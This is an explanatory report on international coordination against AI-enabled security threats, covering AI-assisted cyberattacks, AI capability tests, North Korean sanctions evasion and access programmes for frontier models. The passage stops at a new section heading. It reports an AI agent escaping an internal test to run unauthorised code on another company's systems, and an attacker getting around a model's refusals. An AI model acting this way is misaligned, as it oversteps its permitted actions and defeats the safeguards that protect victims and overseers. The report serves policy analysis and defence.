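# International coordination against AI-enabled security threats, and why it is hard to achieve

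## What are AI-enabled security threats, and who can act on them?

An AI-enabled security threat is a deliberate harm, such as a cyberattack, sanctions evasion or weapons development, that artificial intelligence makes cheaper, faster or possible for more people. Most of the current concern is about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them for ordinary work like writing, research and programming, but a model that can find bugs in a customer's own software can also find them in someone else's. International coordination is any arrangement through which governments, regulators and companies in different countries share warnings, agree on rules or act together. An attacker in one country can use a model from a second to rob a bank in a third, and no single authority has power over all three.

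The word "deliberate" excludes accidents and the slower effects of AI on society at large. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) makes the same distinction, defining misuse as intentionally using a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find harmful. Accidents and misuse can be closely related, however. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a case from July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent, a model that plans and uses tools by itself, got out of an internal test and ran unauthorised code on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not intend this, so it was an accident, but an intruder could use the same abilities on purpose.

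This report covers three kinds of AI-enabled threat. Cyberattack means breaking into computers to spy, steal or disrupt. Illicit finance and fraud include cheating people or banks out of money and evading sanctions and anti-money-laundering controls. Help with biological or chemical weapons means giving someone knowledge that would otherwise require a trained specialist.

Public evidence on the three threats is very uneven. Most measurements concern cyberattacks, because these leave logs and researchers can rehearse them safely on simulated networks. On financial crime, the BIS bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) lists fraud and ransomware (locking a victim's files until the victim pays) among the aims of criminal groups, but does not estimate how much AI adds. North Korean sanctions evasion provides more concrete cases. Forgery, at least, already works well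 enough to matter. Boulanin and colleagues cite the fake audio recording of a candidate that went viral in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election.

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons comes from tests of models rather than from attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023, in chemistry and biology as well as computing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models rapidly overtaking expert baselines. Even with a model that scores well, making a weapon still takes materials, equipment and practice.

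### What has already happened

The best documented attack took place in Mexico. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker breached nine government agencies and copied more than 150 gigabytes of data. The records covered up to 195 million individuals, well above Mexico's population, so they presumably include duplicates or people who have died. Crisanto and colleagues take this account from the security company Gambit Security. The attacker used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to sort through data from hundreds of servers, which would normally require a team of analysts. Gambit estimates that Claude Code carried out about 75% of the remote hacking. An entry-level subscription costs around $20 a month.

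Claude refused some requests and asked for evidence of authorisation, but the attacker found ways around this. The attacker breached several of the agencies using manual methods. Ordinary precautions such as patching and changing credentials could have dealt with many of the flaws involved. AI mainly helped this attacker by letting one person do the work of several, against more targets, in hours instead of days or weeks.

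Anthropic's records show a similar pattern. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the company banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity. It rated 33% of the actors as medium or high risk in the first half of that period and 56% in the second. These figures cover only the customers that one company caught.

For most of 2026 it was unclear whether better models were leading to more attacks. The discovery of vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers can use) had sped up. Aldasoro and colleagues count about ten newly published critical vulnerabilities a day over 2022–25 and almost twenty a day after 1 April 2026, though they caution that the count also rises as the software industry grows and more people look for flaws. Yet *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody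 had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

That changed within about two months. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were combining cheap models with software that security professionals had written for authorised mock attacks. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools are noisy and so easy to detect, for now. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned the public that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI.)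 Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had said that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

Two governments now describe the same trend, which is fairly strong evidence that it is real, but they give little evidence of its size. The NCSC referred to a "marked rise" and CISA to "numerous" attacks without giving numbers, and the FBI named no victims or culprits.

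Other official statements are forecasts. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned at the start of November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The title of NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts changes in the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, but not in attackers' aims.

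### What the tests measure

AISI's tests give a better idea of the most that models can do. Some are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit one weakness to retrieve a hidden token. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model has to chain many steps together, as a real intruder would.

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time (the BIS papers give 68.6%) on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier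 model had completed it. Crisanto and colleagues, writing in September, put the completion rate at six in ten.

The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access.

So AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The company's network has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2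 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The simulated company had no security staff, human or AI, to respond. One Windows protection for stored credentials was off, and the patches dated from before September. A mistake in the network's router let the models reach internal services more directly than AISI had intended. The lack of a security team is probably the most important caveat, since the NCSC has said that AI-driven attacks are noisy. However, many real organisations are worse defended than Zero Energy. Crisanto and colleagues cite a finding that organisations fully fixed only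 26% of the vulnerabilities that CISA defined as critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

The pace matters for coordination as much as the level does. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

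### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for. At mid-2026 prices, those tokens cost $5,000–$10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.5, and as little as $50–$100 on cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek.

AISI's figures are much lower. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost it roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Zorz reports that the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That is about $230 for the BIS's 100 million tokens. Some of the gap may come from the mix of tokens, since output tokens cost more than input tokens and the BIS range depends on the balance between them. Either way, the BIS numbers now look like the top of the range.

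The price of a run can understate the cost of an attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI an estimated $1.19 for a run of the same length, but it got less far on The Last Ones than several older models. These sums also don't cover choosing a target, keeping access and avoiding detection, which Crisanto and colleagues point out attackers still have to do. Even so, a few hundred dollars will not stop a criminal group, let alone a state. Attackers are limited more by whether they can get a capable model without safeguards.

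### How long the best models stay under control

A developer keeps a closed model on its own computers and gives customers access through an interface, so the developer can monitor for misuse, ban accounts, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run a private copy. The developer then permanently loses those options, users can remove any remaining safeguards, and governments cannot recall the copies even if they later agree to do so.

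The lag between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model of similar ability is therefore the time defenders have to prepare. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on narrow tasks. On cyber ranges it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

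If the same lag holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, anyone could have similar abilities between about March and June 2027. This is a rough guide, because AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jumps that began with Mythos Preview. The gap between open-weight and closed models may also have widened again. Aspen Digital reports that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest closed models in a joint British and American evaluation.

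It can also be shorter than it looks. The NCSC found attackers using "illegal API resellers" alongside open models, so some of them already rent closed models through middlemen. An attacker also doesn't need the best model to break into a poorly maintained network. A contributor to Lawfare argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful for a range of offensive tasks, and that it is no longer possible to limit such capabilities to well-meaning users.

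That last claim seems too strong for the top of the range, where a few months' head start lets defenders find and fix flaws first. But any joint response that relies on a developer's control over its model will be useful only for months, and has to be ready before the model is. Patching, arrests and frozen payments don't expire in this way because they work whatever model the attacker used, but they are in the hands of people other than the developer.

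### Who holds which lever

The table sets out what each group can do and what it can see. The entries describe typical powers, which differ between countries.

| Group | What it can do | What it sees | Where its reach stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Pass laws, prosecute, impose sanctions, control exports | Intelligence on foreign governments and criminal groups, much of it secret | Suspects, servers and companies abroad |
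| Cyber agencies | Warn the public, help victims, publish the traces that attackers leave | Incidents that victims report | Usually cannot order a private firm to fix a flaw |
| Financial authorities | Set security rules for banks, inspect them, run exercises | Incidents and weaknesses across one country's financial sector | AI developers and most software makers |
| Banks | Secure their own systems, refuse or freeze payments, report suspicions | Their own networks and their customers' transactions | The other end of a payment, and other banks' customers |
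| AI developers | Refuse requests, close accounts, restrict who may use a model | What users ask of their closed models | Rival models and downloaded copies |
| Cloud providers | Suspend customers and servers | Who rented which machine, and when | What the customer meant to do with it |
| Software makers | Write and distribute the patch | Reports of flaws in their own products | Whether users install the patch |

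Some of these levers have become stronger. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes stricter limits for accounts that the company considers risky. Other levers depend on records held by another organization. The FBI's December warning lists internet addresses that attackers had used, but cautions that cloud platforms reassign addresses, so an address used in an attack may now belong to an innocent customer. Investigators would need the cloud provider's records to find out who had the address on the day of the attack.

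The Mexican breach shows this division in a single attack. Anthropic could see what the attacker asked of Claude, and OpenAI could see what the attacker asked of GPT-4.1, but neither could see the agencies' servers. A request for help with a break-in also reads much like a request for help with a legitimate security test, which is presumably why Claude asked for evidence of authorisation. Each agency had its own logs but could not tell from them that it was one of nine victims. The Mexican government could in principle have compared the nine breaches, but two companies in the United States held the records of what the attacker had asked the models to do. Banks had no reason to notice the breach, and if someone later uses the stolen data to open accounts, a bank will see a doubtful applicant without knowing where the identity came from. A private security company, rather than any of these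 parties, pieced together what had happened.

Pooling such evidence across borders, or using several of these levers at once, requires agreements, which vary in how binding they are. A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. Soft law is a set of agreed standards that creates no legal obligations between states, such as the Basel Committee's principles for banks, although each country may write the standards into its own rules. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company or government can drop without breaking any law.

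## How does AI-assisted sanctions evasion exploit gaps between institutions?

UN sanctions on North Korea are at the binding end of this range, since every UN member state has a legal duty to enforce them. The Security Council first imposed them in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. In 2017 it also barred North Koreans from earning money abroad and gave governments until December 2019 to send them home. North Korea still raises billions of dollars for its weapons, partly because employers, banks, company registries and customs offices in different countries each hold only a small part of the evidence.

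Proliferation financing means raising, moving or providing money or financial services for weapons of mass destruction. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, reports in *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) that international bodies share no standard definition of the term, and that the differences undermine cooperation between countries. FATF's own standard covers only UN sanctions, so in June 2025 it applied to North Korea but not to Iran or Russia. A payment that breaks American law may break no rule in the country where the bank is.

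### AI-assisted and AI-enabled evasion

Aaron Arnold, who investigated North Korean finances for the UN from 2019 to 2021, distinguishes AI-assisted from AI-enabled sanctions evasion in *Algorithms of Evasion* (2026), a paper for the British think tank RUSI. In AI-assisted evasion, a model helps with a single task, such as forging a document. Arnold reserves "AI-enabled" for schemes that models run entirely by themselves, which is much narrower than the usual sense of the term.

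Arnold doesn't always keep to his distinction between AI-assisted and AI-enabled evasion. Later in the paper, he uses "AI-enabled" for evasion that uses AI for automation and scale, and he applies the label to North Korean job applicants who use fake CVs and deepfakes, although people run those schemes. By his stricter definition, all the documented North Korean cases are AI-assisted. He says himself that AI has so far "largely augmented" existing methods.

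The US State Department funded the research, which ran from June to November 2025 and relied mainly on interviews and existing reports. The paper's predictions assume that AI use will keep growing. Its executive summary often says that AI "can" do something when the body of the paper supports the claim with only an argument or a company's blog post, so it helps to check each stage of a scheme separately. Investigators have documented every stage, but no published investigation follows one sum of money from a salary or a theft to a weapons part.

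### Raising the money

North Korea (DPRK) has thousands of programmers who work remotely for foreign companies under false names. They earned roughly $350–800 million in 2024, according to *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that took over from the UN's investigators. Workers may keep as little as 5–10% of their earnings.

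The evidence for AI use is strongest at this stage. The workers use generative AI to write CVs and cover letters, and to make profile pictures of people who don't exist. Some also change their faces live during video interviews. The FBI had warned employers about this by January 2025, as Arnold recounts in an earlier RUSI commentary, *Beware the Robots*. In late 2024, the security company Mandiant found one worker operating at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States.

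When North Koreans evade sanctions by working remotely for foreign companies, each institution sees only part of the evidence. The employer sees an applicant, the freelance platform sees an account, and the payment company sees wages immediately forwarded to an unrelated person in another country. Together these would look very suspicious. The workers also often persuade clients to move to a private messaging app, where the platform can no longer see them. An employer that discovers the truth has reasons to keep quiet, since it may have broken sanctions law and let a hostile state into its systems. A payment company normally reports its suspicions to the authorities in its own country, which doesn't warn the next employer. In one case, a US citizen helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 companies, none of which could see what was happening at the others.

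North Korea earns more from theft than from wages. According to MSMT, the country stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The US government later put the 2025 total above $2 billion, as reported in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

Most of the 2025 money came from a single theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) places the theft on or about 21 February 2025. Arnold wrongly dates it to March, perhaps because his source is an article published on 18 March. The MSMT values the theft at $1.4 billion rather than $1.5 billion.

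It is much less clear that AI mattered in the Bybit theft. MSMT confirms that North Korean hackers use chatbots to write malicious code and phishing messages (fake messages that trick people into giving access). The group that the FBI blames for Bybit has had accounts with ChatGPT and the Chinese service DeepSeek. But the FBI didn't mention AI in its notice, and North Korean hackers stole over $600 million from the company behind the game Axie Infinity in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT existed. AI probably saves these hackers time, but they were already very good at this kind of theft without it.

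AI developers can detect some of this activity through users' chatbot accounts. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that North Korean users had been debugging code and researching cryptocurrency with its tools. OpenAI could see these preparations, but not any theft that followed.

Information spread quickly after the Bybit theft. Within a week, the FBI had published about fifty cryptocurrency addresses and urged exchanges and other services around the world to block them, but it could not require them to do so. The thieves had already spread the money over thousands of addresses, and MSMT believes they had probably turned all of it into cash by September.

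### Hiding the owner and moving the money

The money then has to be held by an owner who isn't obviously North Korean. A shell company, which has little or no real business, can hide its beneficial owner (the person who actually controls it). RUSI gives the example of Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean shipping network that used dozens of shell companies around the world.

People make mistakes when they fill in the forms for these companies. Arnold describes how UN investigators found errors in the registration of a ship, the MT Koti, that led them to evasion networks they hadn't known about. AI could create hundreds of companies with different addresses, directors and websites, and make fewer errors. This seems quite plausible, but it is a forecast, and Arnold names no sanctioned state that has done it. There is even less evidence for his suggestion that AI could design ownership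 chains "mathematically optimised" to hide the owner.

Each company registry records one link in such a chain, and the bank at the end sees whatever documents the customer provides. If the bank refuses the customer, it usually has no way to warn the next bank the customer approaches, which may be in another country under different secrecy rules.

Stolen cryptocurrency is harder to hide, because anyone can read the blockchain, the public ledger of transactions. North Korean launderers swap it repeatedly between currencies and pass it through mixers, services that pool many users' coins to obscure who owns which. Private brokers, mostly in China, then take the coins and pay out ordinary money. Arnold writes that AI systems can study the ledger and keep adjusting the mixing to escape detection, but his source is a blog post about cryptocurrency fraud in general. The MSMT's long chapter on North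 Korean laundering describes brokers, bank cards and accounts in other people's names, but does not mention AI.

A failed theft in March 2024 suggests where AI might help launderers. According to MSMT, people who were probably North Korean IT workers took about $62.5 million from Munchables, a blockchain game that had hired one of them as a developer. They managed to cash out only $6,220 and returned the rest the next day. Some transfer services accepted only small amounts, another had a 14-day waiting period, and the thieves knew far more about programming than about laundering. A good AI model could supply some of the missing knowledge, but it couldn't remove the waiting period, and such delays hinder thieves even when nobody has identified them.

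Once the money reaches a bank, stopping it depends more on politics than on technology. North Korea used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from its IT workers and thefts. Since 2023, governments in the MSMT have repeatedly given China details of the brokers involved, including names and account numbers. China has the power and the legal duty to act on this information, but according to the MSMT, it "did not indicate that it took any action".

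In October and December 2024, three MSMT governments complained to Cambodia about Huione Pay, a payment company that had handled funds stolen by North Korea. Cambodia's central bank then declined to renew the company's licence, but it kept operating. The United States cut off its parent, Huione Group, from the American financial system in October 2025, a year after the first complaint. The Bybit thieves needed only about seven months to cash out everything.

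### Buying the goods

North Korea spends part of the money on things it may not legally buy, including dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Buyers typically order through a company in a third country and lie about what the goods are or where they are going. Arnold describes Iranian agents who sent dozens of enquiries to Western manufacturers while pretending to be in countries free of export controls. Each manufacturer saw only the enquiries it received.

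AI could write more convincing enquiries and forge a matching set of invoices, certificates and customs declarations. Arnold also imagines software that changes a shipment's description depending on how closely each port inspects. He has documented cases of forged shipping papers going back to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, but none in which a sanctioned state used AI to make them. I still think the forgery forecast is one of his stronger ones, because the same tools already produce fake identity documents and the defences are weak.

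Banks that finance trade rarely see the goods, so they have to rely on documents. According to RUSI, some customs services still keep their records on paper.

Officials in the exporting country see a licence application, port officials in the third country see a container, and bank staff see an invoice. The port officials have little reason to ask the manufacturer whether the papers are true, and the exporter's government may never learn that the goods were shipped onward.

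Banks may never see the invoice, because North Korean arms dealers increasingly pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows the dollar. According to MSMT, one purchasing agent planned in 2025 to use stablecoins to buy an armoured vehicle worth nearly $1 million. The stablecoin's issuer can freeze the coins, but someone first has to tell it whose they are.

### Could AI run the whole scheme?

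Arnold expects that networks of AI agents will eventually do all of this together, with a person setting only the goal. Police often break up a smuggling network by arresting the few people it depends on. Arnold thinks this approach is becoming obsolete because software agents are easy to copy and replace.

AI agents have improved a great deal since he finished his research, as AISI's tests on simulated networks show, so his forecast is more credible now than when he made it. But "obsolete" seems too strong for now, because the published North Korean cases depend on people wherever the money passes through the ordinary economy. IT workers need residents of other countries to lend them identities and accounts, and thieves need brokers who can pay out cash. An AI agent can't easily replace these people, so arresting a broker or closing an account still disrupts the schemes.

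### What keeps banks from pooling what they see

AI also seems to help banks detect crime. Arnold cites Project Hertha, a controlled experiment by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in which AI models were 26% better at finding criminal behaviour they had not seen before. Another BIS project, Aurora, found that analysing data jointly across institutions and borders improves detection.

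Arnold's main legal complaint is that banks can't pool transaction data in practice. He writes that a bank in Singapore cannot train its detection model on the transactions of a bank in London, while evaders can learn from leaked records and criminal forums everywhere. He blames privacy law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). However, the GDPR articles he cites concern automated decisions, collecting no more data than necessary, and people's rights to information about their data. Separate articles govern transfers abroad and allow them under conditions. The law therefore probably makes pooling slow and risky rather than forbidding it, though that may be enough for a bank's lawyers to refuse.

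Banks must also explain their decisions to regulators. The models best at spotting complicated schemes are often the hardest to explain. Arnold argues that banks therefore fall back on simple rules, such as flagging payments above a threshold. An evader can find the threshold by gradually increasing payments until one triggers a check. The argument makes sense, but Arnold names no bank that gave up a better model for this reason.

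National rules also differ. The EU's AI law is binding but deals mainly with legitimate uses of AI, and Arnold fears it will discourage banks from building defensive tools. In the United States and Britain, AI security standards for finance are largely voluntary, so an evader can try many banks and use the one with the weakest controls. Sharing how a detection system works helps other banks, but it also helps evaders if the details leak, so banks would have a reason for secrecy even if privacy laws were reformed.

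International standards give little guidance on AI so far. In June 2025 FATF considered the evidence "too nascent to draw conclusions", though it has since published a study of AI and deepfakes. Countries are struggling even with the existing rules. Only 16% of those assessed were enforcing UN proliferation sanctions effectively.

### How the UN lost its investigators

From 2009 to 2024, the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea tried to connect evidence scattered across institutions, and it documented hundreds of cases of sanctions evasion. Crisis Group points out that Russia and China voted to renew the panel's mandate in March 2022 and March 2023, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

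In March 2024 the United States proposed extending the Panel for another year. The Council postponed the vote from 22 March to allow more negotiation. According to Arms Control Today's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to need renewal every year, and the United States refused. China supported the Russian proposal. On 28 March Russia vetoed the extension, China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour (Security Council Report, 2024). Russia said that the Panel was no longer doing its job. It also had a more obvious motive, since it was using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, which UN sanctions forbid North Korea to export.

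The veto ended the Panel but left the sanctions in force. The Panel's mandate expired unless the Council voted to renew it, so one permanent member could end it by vetoing the renewal. Because the sanctions have no expiry date, they remain until the Council votes to lift them, and any permanent member can veto that. Russia's proposal would have let a single permanent member end the sanctions too.

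On 16 October 2024, eleven countries announced the MSMT as a replacement. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2024) gives the veto as the reason. At its first meeting, in February 2025, the team invited more countries to join (Stars and Stripes, 2025). In September 2026 it still had the same eleven members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

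| | UN Panel of Experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the Security Council, renewed each year | From its own members |
| Task | Investigate violations and report to the Council | Investigate violations and publish the results |
| Membership | Eight experts | Officials of eleven governments |
| Evidence | Information from UN member states, its own investigations, public sources | Members' own information, security companies, public sources |
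| Who can end it | Any permanent member of the Council | Its members |

The new team has good access to secrets and to industry. Chainalysis, Mandiant and the freelance platform Upwork all contributed to its October 2025 report, which 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber activities. But many of the report's footnotes read only "MSMT Participating State information", so outsiders can't check them. The team's members are the United States and its partners, all rich democracies, which makes the team easy for others to dismiss. The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) raised this problem of legitimacy early on, and in September 2026 North Korea called the team a "ghost group", according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026).

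The MSMT tried to make up for its lack of authority by warning 35 countries about North Korean workers on their territory, and offering to include their replies, before it published *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). The countries that host the most workers are the hardest to persuade. The report estimates that 20,000–70,000 of these workers are in China and 15,000–30,000 are in Russia, and it accuses the Russian government of disguising those in Russia as students.

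Publicity can still lead to action among governments that already agree. In late October 2026, eleven countries and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Elsewhere, enforcement seems to be weakening. A Seoul human rights group says North Korea's banned coal exports have rebounded without UN oversight, through shipping networks in China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The end of the UN Panel of Experts may not be the main cause, since the Panel could only report violations and Russia has its own reasons to trade.

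The Security Council's sanctions committee still updates its North Korea list, but it no longer has its own panel to investigate compliance. It amended an entry on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

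## What happened when governments, regulators and companies faced the same AI models in 2026?

After Russia's veto ended the UN's panel on North Korean sanctions in 2024, the United States and ten partner countries had to set up their own replacement. Between April and July 2026, some of those partners found they couldn't count on access to the best American AI models either. A private company first chose which organisations could defend themselves using a model that was unusually capable at hacking. The US government then restricted the model's successors, and almost nobody could use them for more than two weeks.

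### Who could use Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it withheld the model because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and other developers would soon have something similar. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

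Anthropic's eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, were all American. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

There was a reasonable case for keeping the list of users short. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers everywhere get the patch, even those who have never used the model. Each extra user also increases the risk of misuse. But Microsoft can't patch software that a bank wrote for itself, and its patches don't help a regulator judge how much danger remains.

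Finance officials ran into this problem at that month's spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Several large American banks were already testing the model, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Most European regulators had not been able to test it, and neither had one big bank, whose Europe-based executive said the threat was serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know. Britain was better placed because its AI Security Institute tested the model in April.

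The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules for the G20 countries, tried to share what its members knew. Tiff Macklem, who heads its committee on risks, told reporters that it would share information "so that everybody is working with the right information", according to Claims Journal. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, also asked Anthropic for a briefing, and Reuters reported on 18 May that the company was set to give one to leading finance ministries and central banks. Bailey had to ask because the FSB has no authority over AI developers. A briefing could help officials judge the threat but wouldn't enable banks to scan their own code.

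The US government was already trying to influence which organisations got access to Anthropic's Mythos. In late April the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that talks about adding organisations were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

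Relations between Anthropic and the US administration were also strained because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, yet US officials were negotiating to use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

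European officials had less leverage. Anthropic did not attend a European Parliament hearing about Mythos on 6 May, citing short notice, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that European Commission officials were due in San Francisco three weeks later to ask for access in person.

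Anthropic widened the programme on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company estimated that, for most of the new organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Crisanto and colleagues list NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, among those with access.

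Published counts of the programme's size differ. Anthropic reports roughly 50 initial partners and about 150 new ones, about 200 in total. Fewer than that may have had the model by mid-June, because each new partner first had to meet security requirements. Crisanto and colleagues give the total as about 150 in their main text, apparently counting only the new organisations.

The newcomers joined eight weeks after the first partners. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimated in July, those eight weeks were between a quarter and a half of the time defenders had to prepare.

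### OpenAI let defenders apply

OpenAI took a different approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, which it had introduced in February. Defenders apply and OpenAI checks who they are. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Everybody gets GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, so that it will help them analyse malicious software or test a patch. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised mock attacks. OpenAI intended this last version to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

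| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| How defenders get in | Anthropic selects organisations | Individuals and organisations apply, and OpenAI verifies them |
| What they get | A model that the public can't use | Mainly a public model with fewer refusals |
| Scale | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as planned in April 2026 |
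| Main weakness | Leaves out most defenders | An attacker may pass as a defender |

Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports the planned scale. Checking so many applicants is hard, and North Korean IT workers have used false papers to pass checks at hundreds of companies. OpenAI's programme limits the damage by still blocking requests such as those to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. It also requires stronger login security, since a thief could otherwise take over a verified account.

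OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. This made Anthropic's caution look less effective, because holding back one model gains little time if a competitor releases another that is nearly as good. Crisanto and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was still better at turning known flaws into working attacks, with 157 successes out of 898 against 120 for GPT-5.5.

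Competition also gave foreign authorities another supplier to approach. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its latest model while the EU was still pressing Anthropic.

### The order of 12 June

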